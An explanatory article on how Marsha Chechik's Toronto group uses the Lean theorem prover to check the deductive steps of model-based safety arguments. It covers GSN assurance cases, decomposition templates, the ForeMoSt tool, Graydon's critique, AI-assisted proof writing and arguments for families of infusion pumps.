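# Marsha Chechik's use of the Lean theorem prover to check model-based safety arguments

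## Safety arguments and the case for checking them by machine

Marsha Chechik, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and her colleagues use Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to test the reasoning in safety arguments for software-controlled systems. To show that an infusion pump is safe, engineers usually split that claim into smaller ones and support each with tests or analyses. The Toronto group checks whether the larger claim must be true if all the smaller ones are. Logan Murphy presented an early version of the work in January 2021, with Chechik, Torin Viger, Alessio Di Sandro and Ramy Shahin as co-authors. Claudio Menghi later joined them for ForeMoSt, a tool meant for engineers who do not write proofs. Since 2024 the group has extended the method to families of related products, which Shahin, Kokaly and Chechik (2021) had also studied.

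Engineers call such an argument an assurance case, or a safety case when the property is safety. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) defines an assurance case as a reasoned argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system will operate as intended for a defined use in a defined environment. Some industries require assurance cases. For example, the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 requires developers to document their verification work in this form. According to Rushby's *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (2013), the case for a real system typically runs to thousands of pages of documents, diagrams, analyses and tests. People traditionally write the argument in ordinary language, and others check it by reading.

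### One claim and what holds it up

Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, is a way of drawing these arguments that came out of the University of York in the early 1990s. Rectangles hold the claims, which the notation calls goals. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning step that replaces one claim with several subclaims, and circles point to the evidence. Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2025), in *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines*, give a fragment small enough to write out in words:

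- Claim: whenever the system model reaches an alarm state, it eventually reaches a safe state.
- Strategy: argue from the result of model checking.
- Subclaim 1: the formula given to the model checker correctly expresses the claim. Evidence: expert opinion.
- Subclaim 2: the model checker found no violation of the formula. Evidence: the checker's output.
- Subclaim 3: if the model checker finds no violation, there is none. Evidence: expert opinion.

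The model here is a labelled transition system, which is a set of states joined by named steps. A pump might move from "infusing" to "alarm" by a step named "air bubble detected", and from there to "stopped". Any path that follows the steps is one possible behaviour of the system.

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about the order of events along such a path. The formula in the example is G(Alarm ⟹ F(Safe)), where G means "at every point" and F means "at some later point". It means that whenever there is an alarm, a safe state eventually follows.

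Model checking automatically searches the model for a path that violates the formula. Such a path is called a counterexample. Engineers find counterexamples useful, but in an assurance case, the evidence is a search that finds none.

The strategy works if the model in the claim is the same one that went into the checker. Suppose all three subclaims are true. The checker reported no violation (subclaim 2), which it does only when every path through the model satisfies the formula (subclaim 3). Every path that satisfies the formula behaves as the original claim requires (subclaim 1), so the claim is true. A project that keeps several versions of a model can easily mix them up, so the argument should state explicitly that the two models are the same.

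Arguments like this one are model-based. Murphy and colleagues use the term for assurance cases whose claims are mainly about system models. They write such a claim as a pair, a model M and a property P, which together assert that M has P. Their models can be programs and even plain sets, as well as state diagrams. Model-based claims suit a proof checker because a model is a mathematical object, so a claim about it can be an exact mathematical statement, unlike "the pump is safe".

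### A bad step and a false premise

An argument of this kind can go wrong because a step does not follow. Delete subclaim 3 from the example and the remaining two no longer guarantee anything, since a faulty model checker could report a clean result for a dangerous model. The general test is short. Subclaims g₁ to gₙ validly support a claim g when

(g₁ ∧ g₂ ∧ … ∧ gₙ) ⟹ g,

that is, when it is impossible for all the subclaims to be true and the claim false. The 2025 paper's term for this is a sound refinement; logicians would call the step deductive.

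An argument can also fail because a premise is false, even if every step is valid. For example, an engineer might misplace a bracket and type G(Alarm) ⟹ F(Safe). The formula now requires a safe state only if the alarm is on the whole time, so a device that raises an alarm once, switches it off and never reaches a safe state would pass. If the checker reports no violation and an expert who reads too fast approves the formula, the step from subclaims to claim is still valid, but Subclaim 1 is false.

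Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, calls the two worries "logic doubt", which is about the reasoning, and "epistemic doubt", which is about what people know of the system. His example is the most common pattern in the field, which argues that a system is safe because it is safe with respect to each of its hazards. This step is valid if the listed hazards are all the hazards there are. Justifying that premise may be a major part of the safety case, and a proof checker does not do it. The GSN standard illustrates its notation with the same pattern and presents the completeness of the hazard list as an assumption, which in GSN means a statement deliberately left without support.

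Lean, an interactive theorem prover, addresses logic doubt. A person writes definitions, a statement and a proof as code, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement. Lean's makers originally intended it for software verification, as the blog post *Lean-ing into Software Engineering* recounts, though many mathematicians now use it. If an engineer states the claim and subclaims in Lean, and Lean accepts a proof that the subclaims entail the claim, then the argument cannot fail at that step.

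The guarantee covers only what someone has put into formal terms. Murphy and colleagues allow an engineer to leave a property in English, but warn that this lowers confidence in the argument. Their theory also assumes that a person or program can decide whether a piece of evidence is adequate for a claim, and it assumes nothing about how. An assurance case counts as "supported" when every piece of evidence is adequate and every strategy is valid, and one may infer the top claim from a supported case. That inference is easy to prove, but meeting the two conditions takes more work. Lean helps directly with the second, the validity of the strategies.

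### What two reviewers found in three safety cases

Before the Toronto work, Rushby (2010) proposed in *Formalism in Safety Cases* that suitable formal languages would let a computer check safety arguments. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how often arguments contain bad steps and how often human readers miss them. The literature on both points relies heavily on one small study from 2006.

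Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, who worked at the University of Virginia and NASA's Langley Research Center, wrote *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that were organized clearly enough for people without expert knowledge of the field to read. Two of the researchers read all three independently, marked any reasoning that looked faulty, then compared notes to agree on which passages were real fallacies. They judged the form of the arguments, not whether the systems were safe. The last column below is calculated from the other counts.

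| Safety case | Length reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Agreed fallacies | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closer vertical spacing of aircraft over Europe | 9 pages | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Radioactive waste store in Opalinus Clay, Switzerland | 22 pages | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Air traffic management for the whole of European airspace | 2 pages | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

All three cases contained fallacies, 45 in total, and only 8 were spotted by both reviewers. This overlap is strikingly low, but it needs careful interpretation. The Swiss case had only two fallacies, both found by reviewer A, who also flagged a third passage that the pair later judged sound. Reviewer B found nothing wrong with that case. The two European air traffic cases were preliminary documents. The researchers used two reviewers to catch more fallacies, not to measure agreement. When the same faulty inference kept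 recurring in the first case, reviewer A flagged only the first few instances, while B flagged every one.

That last habit accounts for a good part of the gap, but not all of it. Counting the repeated inference as a single fallacy lowers the total from 45 to 31 and the number that both reviewers caught from 8 to 5, so the share caught by both hardly changes, from about 18% to 16%. The two reviewers had at least basic training in fallacies and read the same pages, but they mostly found different faults. With only two readers and three documents, a bigger study could easily produce a different figure.

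The kinds of fault matter as much as the number. In the aircraft-spacing case, one claim was that there was enough direct evidence that the design of flight crew training was valid. Three of its four premises were only that various parts of the training had been specified, which has no bearing on whether the training is any good. In the whole-airspace case, one argument was that the airspace was safe because each region was safe. Both reviewers noticed that this left out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to a neighbouring region.

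A proof checker would help somewhat with the second example. Given a reasonable formal definition of safe airspace, anyone trying to prove the step would get stuck at the borders between regions and would have to add the missing premise. A checker would help less with the first example, where the difficulty is deciding what "valid training" means and what counts as evidence of it. Graydon also pointed out in *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015) that none of the 45 is strictly a formal fallacy. The study is therefore good evidence that safety arguments contain poor reasoning and that careful readers overlook it, but much weaker evidence that Lean would catch what they overlook.

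Oversimplification, an entry in Greenwell and colleagues' taxonomy, applies to model-based arguments in particular. It means citing evidence from a model of a system without showing that the model corresponds to the system. Every claim in the alarm example is about the model, so even a flawless proof would not show that the real device behaves the same way.

Rushby took the study as a sign that human review is not especially reliable and that mechanical support could add precision. He added in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) that people tend to look for information that confirms what they already believe, and that a custom-built safety case may have few readers besides its developers and the regulator. He also discussed the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which exploded in mid-air, killing everyone on board. He called that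 case egregiously flawed and described malpractice on that level as essentially a failure to disclose known hazards, which checking the logic would not have corrected.

### Checking fragments only

The Toronto group does not want to put whole safety cases in Lean. In the January talk, *Provably Deductive Assurance Cases*, Murphy, Chechik and colleagues (2021) concluded that formalizing and automating an entire assurance case is neither realistic nor desirable. They said an assurance case is not a formal proof and "not even an informal proof". Most of its reasoning is inductive: the evidence makes a conclusion likely without guaranteeing it. Their sample sentence is "Evidence suggests that errors are sufficiently unlikely", which formal notation cannot turn into a theorem. An assurance case also has to make sense to stakeholders with different backgrounds, many of whom do not read formal logic.

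The speakers proposed the narrower step of picking out the parts of an assurance case where deductive reasoning can be made explicit and checking those parts formally. Assurance cases do rely on deductive steps, usually without making them explicit, and some of those steps are faulty. The speakers cited the 2006 study on this point, and Rushby's 2015 report on the unreliability of manual review. They hoped to use Lean both to prove properties of claims and to help produce formal evidence that an assurance case could cite.

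Rushby went further and recommended that every step from subclaims to a claim be deductive, so that all the uncertainty lies at the bottom of the argument, where evidence supports the lowest claims. A reviewer can check deductive steps one at a time, deciding for each whether the subclaims imply the claim. There is no agreed standard for judging an inductive step, and authors are tempted to add extra material "just in case". Rushby called the proposal radical and left open whether engineers could follow it in practice. The Toronto position is less demanding, because an engineer can have one strategy checked and leave the surrounding argument in English. The inductive steps in that surrounding argument still depend on the kind of review that did so poorly in 2006.

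Murphy and colleagues chose claims about labelled transition systems for their first fragments, describing these systems as simple, useful and ubiquitous. They could also build on a set of templates from 2020, each a reusable form of strategy with a stated condition for being valid.

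## Proving in Lean that subclaims entail a claim

Viger, Salay and colleagues (2020), in *Just Enough Formality in Assurance Argument Structures*, worked out those templates by hand rather than in Lean. They formalized a few common kinds of strategy and proved that each is valid under a given condition. They knew of no earlier set of assurance-case templates with such proofs.

Every claim in their framework has the same shape. There is a set X and a property P, and the claim is that everything in the set has the property:

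∀x ∈ X, P(x).

In the 2020 paper, the members of X are executions, which are paths through a labelled transition system. The claim "the pump never gives a double dose" therefore becomes a statement about every execution of the pump's model. An engineer can split such a claim by dividing either the set or the property, and there is a template for each.

### Splitting the set

Domain decomposition keeps the property P and divides the set into parts. Each subclaim is that everything in one part has P. Mathematicians would call this a proof by cases, and it works if the cases leave nothing out. Murphy and colleagues, in their 2025 paper, write the condition with S for the original set and X₁ to Xₙ for the parts:

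S ⊆ X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ.

To prove the claim from the subclaims, let x be any member of S. By the condition, x lies in at least one of the parts, say Xₖ. One of the subclaims is that everything in Xₖ has P, so x has P. Since x was arbitrary, everything in S has P. The proof still holds if the parts overlap or contain things outside S.

The 2020 version is slightly more elaborate. The engineer chooses a way of sorting executions, for example by how many tiles a cleaning robot has cleaned, and then divides the possible values into groups. Every execution must get a value, and every possible value must belong to at least one group. Viger and colleagues found an existing argument that did not meet these seemingly obvious requirements.

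That argument was about a lane management system, which keeps a car safely in its lane. The claim was that the system always detects its own failures, and the subclaims were that it detects failures in each subsystem. But two subsystems can each work correctly and still interact badly, and no subclaim covered that kind of failure because it doesn't belong to a single subsystem. The whole-airspace case had much the same gap, at the handoff of an aircraft from one region to the next.

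To repair the argument, the researchers divided up the possible failures instead of the subsystems and added a subclaim about interactions. They also added a claim that the list was complete, meaning that there are no other subsystems and every failure is either in a subsystem or in an interaction between subsystems. The original argument had assumed this without stating it. Now that it is an explicit claim, it needs support like any other, and a reviewer can object to it.

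The researchers found this gap by comparing the argument with a template, without using a theorem prover. Part of the method's benefit therefore comes from having to answer the template's questions, which an engineer can do by hand. The example is only one fragment of one safety case, so it gives little idea of how often templates would reveal such faults.

### Splitting the property

Property decomposition keeps the set and replaces P with several other properties, P₁ to Pₙ. The step is valid if every execution that has all of P₁ to Pₙ also has P. This condition is close to the definition of a valid step, so the general template saves little work, and someone still has to prove that the chosen properties together imply P. Viger and colleagues therefore identified some common forms of property decomposition for which this proof is already done.

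In the simplest form, P just means "P₁ and P₂ and so on", and there is almost nothing to prove. Another form is induction, which the researchers illustrate with a robot that cleans a floor of square tiles. Some tiles are hazardous and some have objects lying on them. The claim is that the robot never becomes damaged, and it splits into two subclaims:

- The robot starts undamaged.
- No single step takes it from an undamaged state to a damaged one.

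If both are true, the robot is undamaged at the start and after every step. The subclaim about single steps is too big to check all at once, so the researchers split it by domain decomposition. They separated the robot's actions from changes in its surroundings, such as an object landing on a tile, and then considered each action separately: moving, cleaning, vacuuming and staying still.

For the cleaning action, they used decomposition by contrapositive, the usual argument from a list of hazards. In the model, cleaning can damage the robot only if its tile is hazardous or has an object on it, so if the robot never cleans either kind of tile, cleaning never damages it. In general, if at least one of the hazards H₁ to Hₙ has occurred whenever P fails, then showing that none of them occurs proves P.

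### Hazards left off the list

A small example shows which omissions Lean can catch. Suppose an engineer lists three hazards for an infusion pump: air in the tube, an overdose and a flat battery. The claim is that the design controls every hazard on the list. The engineer writes one subclaim about air in the tube and another about overdoses, and forgets the battery. The coverage condition is then

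{air, overdose, battery} ⊆ {air} ∪ {overdose},

which is false. With a short finite list, Lean can go through the members one by one and prove that the condition fails. The engineer adds a subclaim about the battery, and Lean accepts the step.

Suppose the tube can also become blocked, so that the patient gets too little of the drug, but nobody thought of this. Lean still accepts the same proof, because the set on the left contains only what the engineer typed and Lean has no other information about pumps.

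Decomposition by contrapositive is somewhat more demanding because the engineer has to prove that every unsafe execution of the model involves a listed hazard. If the model includes blocked tubes and counts them as unsafe, the proof will fail on them, and the engineer will discover that the list omits them. But the proof will succeed despite the omission if the model has no blocked tubes. A more detailed model lets Lean expose more omissions, but someone who understands pumps has to supply the details.

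### A vending machine

By January 2021 the group had written the framework in Lean, which Murphy and colleagues said in their talk was easy enough. The Lean version is a little more general, since the members of X can be objects of any type. It has one theorem for each template, proving that any strategy that meets the template's condition is valid, so an engineer who uses the template has to prove only that the condition is met. This reuse matters because formalizing and verifying an assurance case's arguments takes a lot of work, as the group later noted in *PLACIDUS* (2024).

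The speakers used a vending machine as their example. The engineer draws the machine as a labelled transition system in MMINT-A, the group's Eclipse-based tool for building and maintaining assurance cases linked to system models. MMINT-A translates the drawing into Lean. The engineer then specifies a claim and its subclaims, and gets back a script that proves, or partly proves, that the subclaims entail the claim. The script consists of tactics, which are commands that Lean follows to carry out each stage of a proof.

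Specifying the claims would normally mean writing Lean code. The speakers did not want to force MMINT-A's users to learn Lean, so they provided a catalogue of about 30 temporal-logic patterns, based on a 1999 collection by Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett. A pattern is a sentence with blanks for events. For example, "P precedes Q" means that if Q happens, P must have happened first. The engineer chooses a pattern and fills in events such as "pay", "serve" and "restart", and MMINT-A generates the Lean code.

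Take the claim that pay precedes restart, with two subclaims: pay precedes serve, and serve precedes restart. The step is valid because "precedes" is transitive, like "is taller than". A simplified proof in current Lean, which treats an execution as a series of numbered moments, looks like this:

```lean
def Precedes (a b : Nat → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ j, b j → ∃ i, i < j ∧ a i

theorem pay_before_restart {pay serve restart : Nat → Prop}
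    (paidFirst : Precedes pay serve)
    (servedFirst : Precedes serve restart) :
    Precedes pay restart := by
  intro k hk
  obtain ⟨j, hjk, hj⟩ := servedFirst k hk
  obtain ⟨i, hij, hi⟩ := paidFirst j hj
  exact ⟨i, Nat.lt_trans hij hjk, hi⟩
```

The definition at the top means that whenever b happens, at some moment j, there is an earlier moment i at which a happened. The theorem then lists the two subclaims, under the names `paidFirst` and `servedFirst`, followed by the claim. The proof starts after the word `by`:

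- The `intro` line picks any moment k at which the machine restarts.
- Since serve precedes restart, there is an earlier moment j at which the machine served something.
- Since pay precedes serve, there is a still earlier moment i at which someone paid.
- The last line puts these together: i comes before j and j comes before k, so i comes before k.

If the machine never restarts, there is no such k and the claim holds automatically.

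The proof uses no facts about vending machines, so Lean has checked only the reasoning and nothing about the machine. The speakers' own version, a stored lemma named `by_transitive`, also holds for every labelled transition system.

Without the subclaim that pay precedes serve, the proof can no longer get from j back to i, because the remaining subclaim does not entail the claim. The execution "serve, restart", in which nobody pays, is a counterexample. Serve precedes restart, so the remaining subclaim is true of this execution, but the claim is false of it.

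The same execution reveals a likely mistake in the talk. On the speakers' slide, the claim is again that pay precedes restart, but a subclaim built from a pattern called "absent before" replaces "pay precedes serve". By the talk's own lemma, pay precedes serve if serve is absent before pay and pay happens at some point. On the slide, pay is instead absent before serve, and the premise that pay happens is missing.

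Read this way, the step on the slide is invalid. In the execution "serve, restart", nobody pays before the machine serves, and serve precedes restart, so both subclaims are true but the claim is false. Swapping the two events back would not be enough to fix the step, because a ban on serving before payment rules out nothing in an execution where nobody pays. This is probably only a typing error on a slide, but an engineer filling in blanks from a menu could easily make the same mistake, and attempting a proof would reveal it.

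### When the search finds no proof

The program that searches for proofs depends on the catalogue. If engineers choose all their properties from its roughly 30 patterns, the group can prove lemmas in advance about how the patterns combine, for the program to try. The program first checks the pattern of the claim, then goes through the subclaims in turn and tries any lemma that fits.

In the vending-machine example with the two "precedes" subclaims, the program finds "pay precedes serve", takes "serve" as a possible middle link and tries transitivity. This requires "pay precedes serve" and "serve precedes restart", and the program has both. Another stored lemma covers the case in which Q never happens, which makes "P precedes Q" true. Each time a lemma applies, the program adds a line to the script.

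If the search fails, the engineer has learned only that the program found no proof. The step may be invalid, or it may be valid but depend on a lemma that nobody has stored.

A step can be valid for one machine but invalid in general. For example, if a vending machine cannot serve anyone who has not paid, the execution "serve, restart" is impossible on that machine, so "serve precedes restart" alone implies that pay precedes restart. Proving this would require using the machine's transitions, but the lemmas shown in the talk don't use them because they hold for all machines.

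An engineer who treats every failed proof search as a refutation will throw away good arguments, while one who gets used to failures may keep a bad one. A counterexample would show that an argument is bad, but the program in the talk returns only a full or partial script.

Better answers are possible for ordinary temporal-logic formulas, because algorithms can decide whether one set of formulas entails another and produce a counterexample if it does not. *Property Refinement in Linear Temporal Logic* addresses a related problem, the overlap between properties that makes model checkers repeat work. A tool limited to the 2021 catalogue could use an entailment checker alongside or instead of its lemmas. Lean's advantages are that it produces a proof its kernel can recheck and that it can handle claims that temporal logic cannot express, such as the one about the list of hazards.

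Proof search has also improved a great deal since 2021. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a method in which an AI model first tries to write a complete Lean proof. If that fails, the system breaks the theorem into smaller ones and tries to prove those, using Lean's error messages to repair failed attempts and splitting again where necessary. It then reassembles the pieces, and Lean checks the result against the original theorem. The method is for verifying programs, but a similar search could be used on a safety argument's theorems. Such a search is much less likely to miss a valid step just because it lacks a stored lemma, though a failure would still not prove the step invalid.

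The 2021 software is more out of date than the theorems. The speakers were using Lean 3 and listed Lean 4, with a question mark, under future work. In March 2025 Pawagi (2025), an undergraduate looking for a course project, listed Murphy's temporal-logic library among three more or less unmaintained Lean 3 projects that did not seem to have a Lean 4 version. Newer tools can do some of the same work. *LeanLTL*, by Vin, Miller and Fremont, presents a Lean 4 library that combines temporal logic with any other Lean expression, so that a property can refer to quantities such as a dose or a temperature. But safety cases may have to last as long as the systems they describe, and reviewers can make only limited use of a proof that no current version of Lean can read.

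The speakers called their formalizations simple and not necessarily novel, and said they had to make trade-offs involving usability, expressiveness, automation and the difficulty of connecting Lean to other tools. That October the group presented its approach to researchers in model-driven engineering in *A Lean Approach to Building Valid Model-Based Safety Arguments* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2021). The same year the group also examined the difficulties that safety-case writers have with theorem provers, which became the main concern of ForeMoSt.

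## ForeMoSt: proofs for engineers who do not write proofs

Checking a strategy in Lean normally requires knowledge of formal methods, which few safety engineers have. The Toronto group built the ForeMoSt framework to help them use Lean. In *The ForeMoSt approach to building valid model-based safety arguments*, Viger, Murphy and colleagues (2023) extended the 2021 method and tried it on case studies from the literature. The paper appeared online in 2022 and in *Software and Systems Modeling* in October 2023.

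An engineer sees a diagram with a box that reads "after an alarm, the pump reaches a safe state". To state that claim in Lean, someone has to define the pump's states and what counts as an execution, then write a formula about every execution. The group designed ForeMoSt to bridge these two levels of detail. As with the vending machine, the engineer works with diagrams and menus in MMINT-A, and the software produces the Lean code.

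According to the MMINT project, MMINT-A includes a GSN editor, provably deductive strategies, and checks on whether a decomposition is correct. It can also assess the impact of a change, which is important because a proof about a model may not hold after the model changes.

### What the case studies tested

Viger and colleagues wanted the case studies to show that ForeMoSt could validate and add to published assurance cases, support arguments about systems with large models, and handle different types of model.

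A large model causes more trouble when a step depends on what the particular system can do, or when the evidence for a subclaim comes from searching the model. The vending-machine proof, by contrast, would be the same for a machine with a million states.

The paper's abstract mentions no trial with engineers outside the group, although ForeMoSt is meant for them. The case studies are evidence that the tool can handle certain arguments, but not that a safety engineer can use it. A trial could show, for example, how often engineers choose the wrong pattern or conclude from a failed proof search that their argument is bad.

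In January 2021 the group still listed going beyond labelled transition systems as future work. The ForeMoSt paper also formalizes component contracts. A contract states what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. For example, a pump's motor might guarantee that it stops whenever it receives a stop signal, assuming its power supply works. Engineers can then argue that the whole system meets its contract because the components meet theirs.

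The group's formalization of contracts is simpler than OCRA's, an existing tool for checking them. OCRA supports discrete traces, in which behaviour is a sequence of separate steps, and hybrid traces, in which quantities such as a drug's concentration can also change continuously. The Lean version supports only discrete traces. It also assumes synchronous communication, in which a component receives a signal in the same step that another sends it.

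Suppose a sensor detects air in the tube and signals the motor to stop. In a synchronous model, the motor receives the signal immediately, but in a real pump the signal might arrive late, and the motor might push the air further down the tube before stopping. A proof about the synchronous model would not rule this out. The researchers adopted these restrictions for simplicity, and a fuller formalization could remove them, but anyone who relies on the proofs needs to know about them.

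### Graydon's objection

A tool that engineers find easy to use is worth little if checking the logic does not make systems safer. Graydon raised this doubt about formal assurance arguments in 2015, in the paper subtitled "A Solution In Search of a Problem?", where Graydon also pointed out that the 2006 study had found no strictly formal fallacies.

Graydon searched four digital libraries for "formal safety argument" and "formal security argument", reading only the first sixty results when there were many. The searches produced 72 candidates, 20 of which proposed or discussed formalizing such arguments. Some of the 20 only made the grammar of the diagrams precise. Eleven suggested expressing at least some of the argument's content in symbolic logic, as the Toronto group later did, and four of those mentioned checking it by machine.

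None of the 20 papers gave substantial evidence of a benefit, although six claimed or implied that machine checking would justify more confidence in an argument. Only Rushby acknowledged that the benefit was a hypothesis in need of testing. Graydon alone selected the papers and may have missed some, but the survey covered a wide range of proposals.

The objection rests on the difference between formal and informal fallacies. A formal fallacy is visible even if every term is replaced with a meaningless symbol. For example, "A implies B, and B is true, so A is true" is a bad argument whatever A and B mean. An informal fallacy depends on the meaning of the terms. Graydon wrote a short program in Prolog, a logic programming language, with the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers. Prolog derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river, which follows logically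 from the premises even though they use "bank" in two different senses.

One of the surveyed papers had cited the 2006 study as evidence that logical fallacies are common in safety arguments. Graydon went through the kinds of fallacy in that study and explained how each could survive a proof check:

| Kind of fallacy | Number found | How it could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | The writer adds a rule that makes unsuitable premises support the claim |
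| Ambiguous language | 10 | The symbols still get their meaning from ordinary words |
| Omitting key evidence | 5 | The checker has no information about which evidence matters |
| Red herring | 5 | The writer adds a rule that makes an irrelevant premise count |
| Hasty generalization | 4 | The set in the proof may leave out real cases |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | The writer asserts a false rule that leads to the conclusion |
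| Fallacy of composition | 2 | Real parts may interact in ways that the proof ignores |

A proof checker stops people from drawing conclusions that their formal premises do not support. But Graydon complained that nobody knew how often safety arguments contain such mistakes, or how often human reviewers miss them.

Formalization could also make a system less safe. If managers, mechanical engineers and operators can no longer follow the safety argument, they may make mistakes when they run or modify the system, and these mistakes could outnumber the ones that proof checking prevents.

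Graydon proposed experiments on five points:

- Ask one group of volunteers to review an argument for informal fallacies only and another to look for formal ones as well. Compare how long they take, and count the formal fallacies they miss.
- Time volunteers while they formalize an argument.
- Measure how quickly typical readers of safety cases read a formal version and how well they understand it, compared with an ordinary version.
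- Compare the mistakes people make when they fill in templates by hand with those they make using a tool that checks the entries.
- Test whether formalization changes how long assessors take to judge if evidence is sufficient, and how closely they agree.

The ForeMoSt case studies tested what the tool can handle, so they do not settle any of these points.

### How far partial formalization answers it

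The concern that the Toronto approach answers best is who can read the argument. The GSN diagram keeps its claims in English and the Lean code is kept behind it, so a manager can read the diagram and ignore the code. But the manager has to trust that the English and the Lean mean the same thing. Templates can also make the diagram longer, as when the researchers added a completeness claim to the lane management argument. Graydon's reading experiment would therefore still be useful.

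The approach is also better at catching errors than Graydon's examples suggest, if the model contains enough detail. One of those examples is the rule that software meets its deadlines if someone has reviewed the code and the unit tests have passed. When "reviewed", "passed" and "meets deadlines" are just symbols, an engineer can type in this rule and a proof checker will use it. In the Toronto framework, meeting a deadline can be a property of the model's executions. The engineer then has to prove that every execution meets the deadline, and a code review does not help with the proof. The engineer loses this protection by leaving the property in English or adding the rule as an assumption.

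The researchers also caught a fallacy of composition in the lane management argument because their template requires a complete list of cases. But a hurried engineer could assert that the list is complete without proving it, and Lean would accept that as a premise.

Graydon also warned about formalizing only part of an argument. Rushby had hoped that machine checking would let expert reviewers spend their time on the parts that need it, but reviewers cannot always judge a premise without seeing how the argument uses it. Suppose a test measures how long a software task takes when nothing interrupts it. The result is harmless if a later step allows for interruptions, but dangerous if the argument treats it as the longest time the task could take. Experts therefore still have to read the formal part, though they can spend less time on its logic.

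The unchecked parts remain a weak point too. *Who Watches the Watchers* describes a test of a compression library whose developers had a Lean proof that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original. In that test, an AI agent ran the software more than 105 million times with unusual inputs. It found no memory flaws in the verified code, but it did find a way to disable the archive parser, which nobody had verified, and a memory bug in the software that runs Lean programs.

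### Cheaper proofs

Graydon also asked whether formalization is worth the effort, and writing proofs takes far less effort now than it did in 2015. AI systems now write most of the proof code in some Lean projects. *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions* (Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues, 2026) describes one such project. It concerns Move, a language for financial contracts that run on blockchains. Move's borrow checker rejects programs that might keep using a reference to data that no longer exists. The researchers designed a new one and proved in Lean that the programs it accepts are free of such errors.

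One of them, Ilya Sergey, produced the Lean development with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant. The development has about 39,000 lines, with no gaps in the proofs, and its active phase took 27 working days. Nowacki and colleagues say that this would traditionally take a person-year. A 2026 talk from the nonprofit that develops Lean gives an estimate of five to six months without AI. At 21 working days a month, AI made the work about nine times as fast by the first estimate and four or five times as fast by the second. Both are guesses, since nobody did the same project without AI. In *Mechanising a Regex-Based Borrow Checker*, Sergey (2026) dates his first experiments to May 2024, so the 27 days leave out some preparation.

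Sergey rarely wrote proof code himself. He set out the borrow checker's rules, broke large proofs into smaller ones and intervened when the AI tried to prove something false. He estimates that this guidance took about 30% of the effort. Failed proofs also exposed three mistakes in the rules. Two were errors in how the rules were written in Lean, and the third was a design fault that made the checker reject valid programs. The Move team confirmed and fixed the design fault. Attempting a proof can therefore reveal real mistakes, as the Toronto group hopes, though these were in a programming language's rules and not in a safety argument.

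The AI was best at repairing proofs after a change. When Sergey extended the work to cover vectors, the change affected more than 30 files but took only a day. Engineers have to update safety cases as systems change, so repairing proofs quickly could be more useful to them than getting the first one quickly.

Results vary between projects. *I Spent $3,000 on Claude Trying to Prove a Theorem* describes four attempts at a proof in Rocq, another theorem prover, after which a student finished the remaining cases in two days. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously and wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, producing the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. According to Anthropic's technical report, the code is not yet in a form that Lean's main mathematics library would accept. Code on that scale could be hard to maintain,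 but the steps in a safety argument usually need much shorter proofs, such as the four-line proof for the vending machine.

The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observes that people no longer need to write Lean code themselves. This removes much of the difficulty that ForeMoSt was meant to address. An engineer can describe a claim in English and have an AI system write the Lean statement and the proof. Someone still has to build the model and check that the statement means what the engineer intended. The pattern catalogue may now be more useful for reading statements than for writing them, because it is easier for an engineer to learn what 30 patterns mean than to learn to read arbitrary Lean code.

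A proof of the wrong statement is no help, even if it was easy to produce. On the blog Proofs and Intuitions, Feng and Sergey (2026) reported that 10% of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code had proved too weak when tested. The Move researchers faced the same risk because AI had written most of their definitions. They ran their checker on 156 programs from the Move compiler's tests and compared its results with the existing checker's. They also used concrete examples to confirm that their theorem's 23 preconditions could all be true together, since a theorem whose preconditions can't all be true never applies to anything.

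Engineers can do something similar to the second check by making sure their subclaims do not contradict one another, because contradictory subclaims entail any claim. The first check is harder to copy, because Sergey had programs for which the right answer was already known, and engineers have no such answer for whether an infusion pump is safe.

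## One safety argument for a family of infusion pumps

Infusion pumps come in many versions. A basic pump might only deliver a drug, while another also checks the drug type and has a display. Murphy and colleagues wanted a single argument for a family of pumps, from which engineers could extract the argument for any particular pump. They built it from arguments about a single model, such as the alarm example, where the claim is that a safe state eventually follows every alarm.

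### From the claim to the device

The alarm claim rests on three subclaims: the formula expresses the claim, the model checker found no violation, and a clean result from the checker can be trusted. Murphy and colleagues turn these into exact statements. Let Exec(M) be the set of paths through the model M, Words(ψ) the set of all conceivable paths that satisfy the formula ψ, and Good the set of paths on which a safe state follows every alarm. The subclaims become:

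- Subclaim 1: Words(ψ) ⊆ Good.
- Subclaim 2: The checker's result for M and ψ is "ok".
- Subclaim 3: If the result is "ok", then Exec(M) ⊆ Words(ψ).

Subclaims 2 and 3 together give Exec(M) ⊆ Words(ψ). Adding subclaim 1 gives

Exec(M) ⊆ Words(ψ) ⊆ Good,

so every path through the model is good, which is the claim. Subclaims 1 and 3 still depend on expert opinion.

The paper's definitions don't quite satisfy Subclaim 1. The formal claim requires the safe state to come strictly after the alarm, but F means "now or later", so the formula G(Alarm ⟹ F(Safe)) also accepts a safe state at the same moment as the alarm. Suppose a pump stops, which counts as safe, at the moment it raises an alarm, then starts infusing again and never reaches another safe state. Its path satisfies the formula but is not in Good.

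The mismatch does no harm in a model where no alarm state is also a safe state. Engineers could remove it by writing G(Alarm ⟹ X(F(Safe))), where X means "at the next point". The step from the subclaims to the claim is valid either way.

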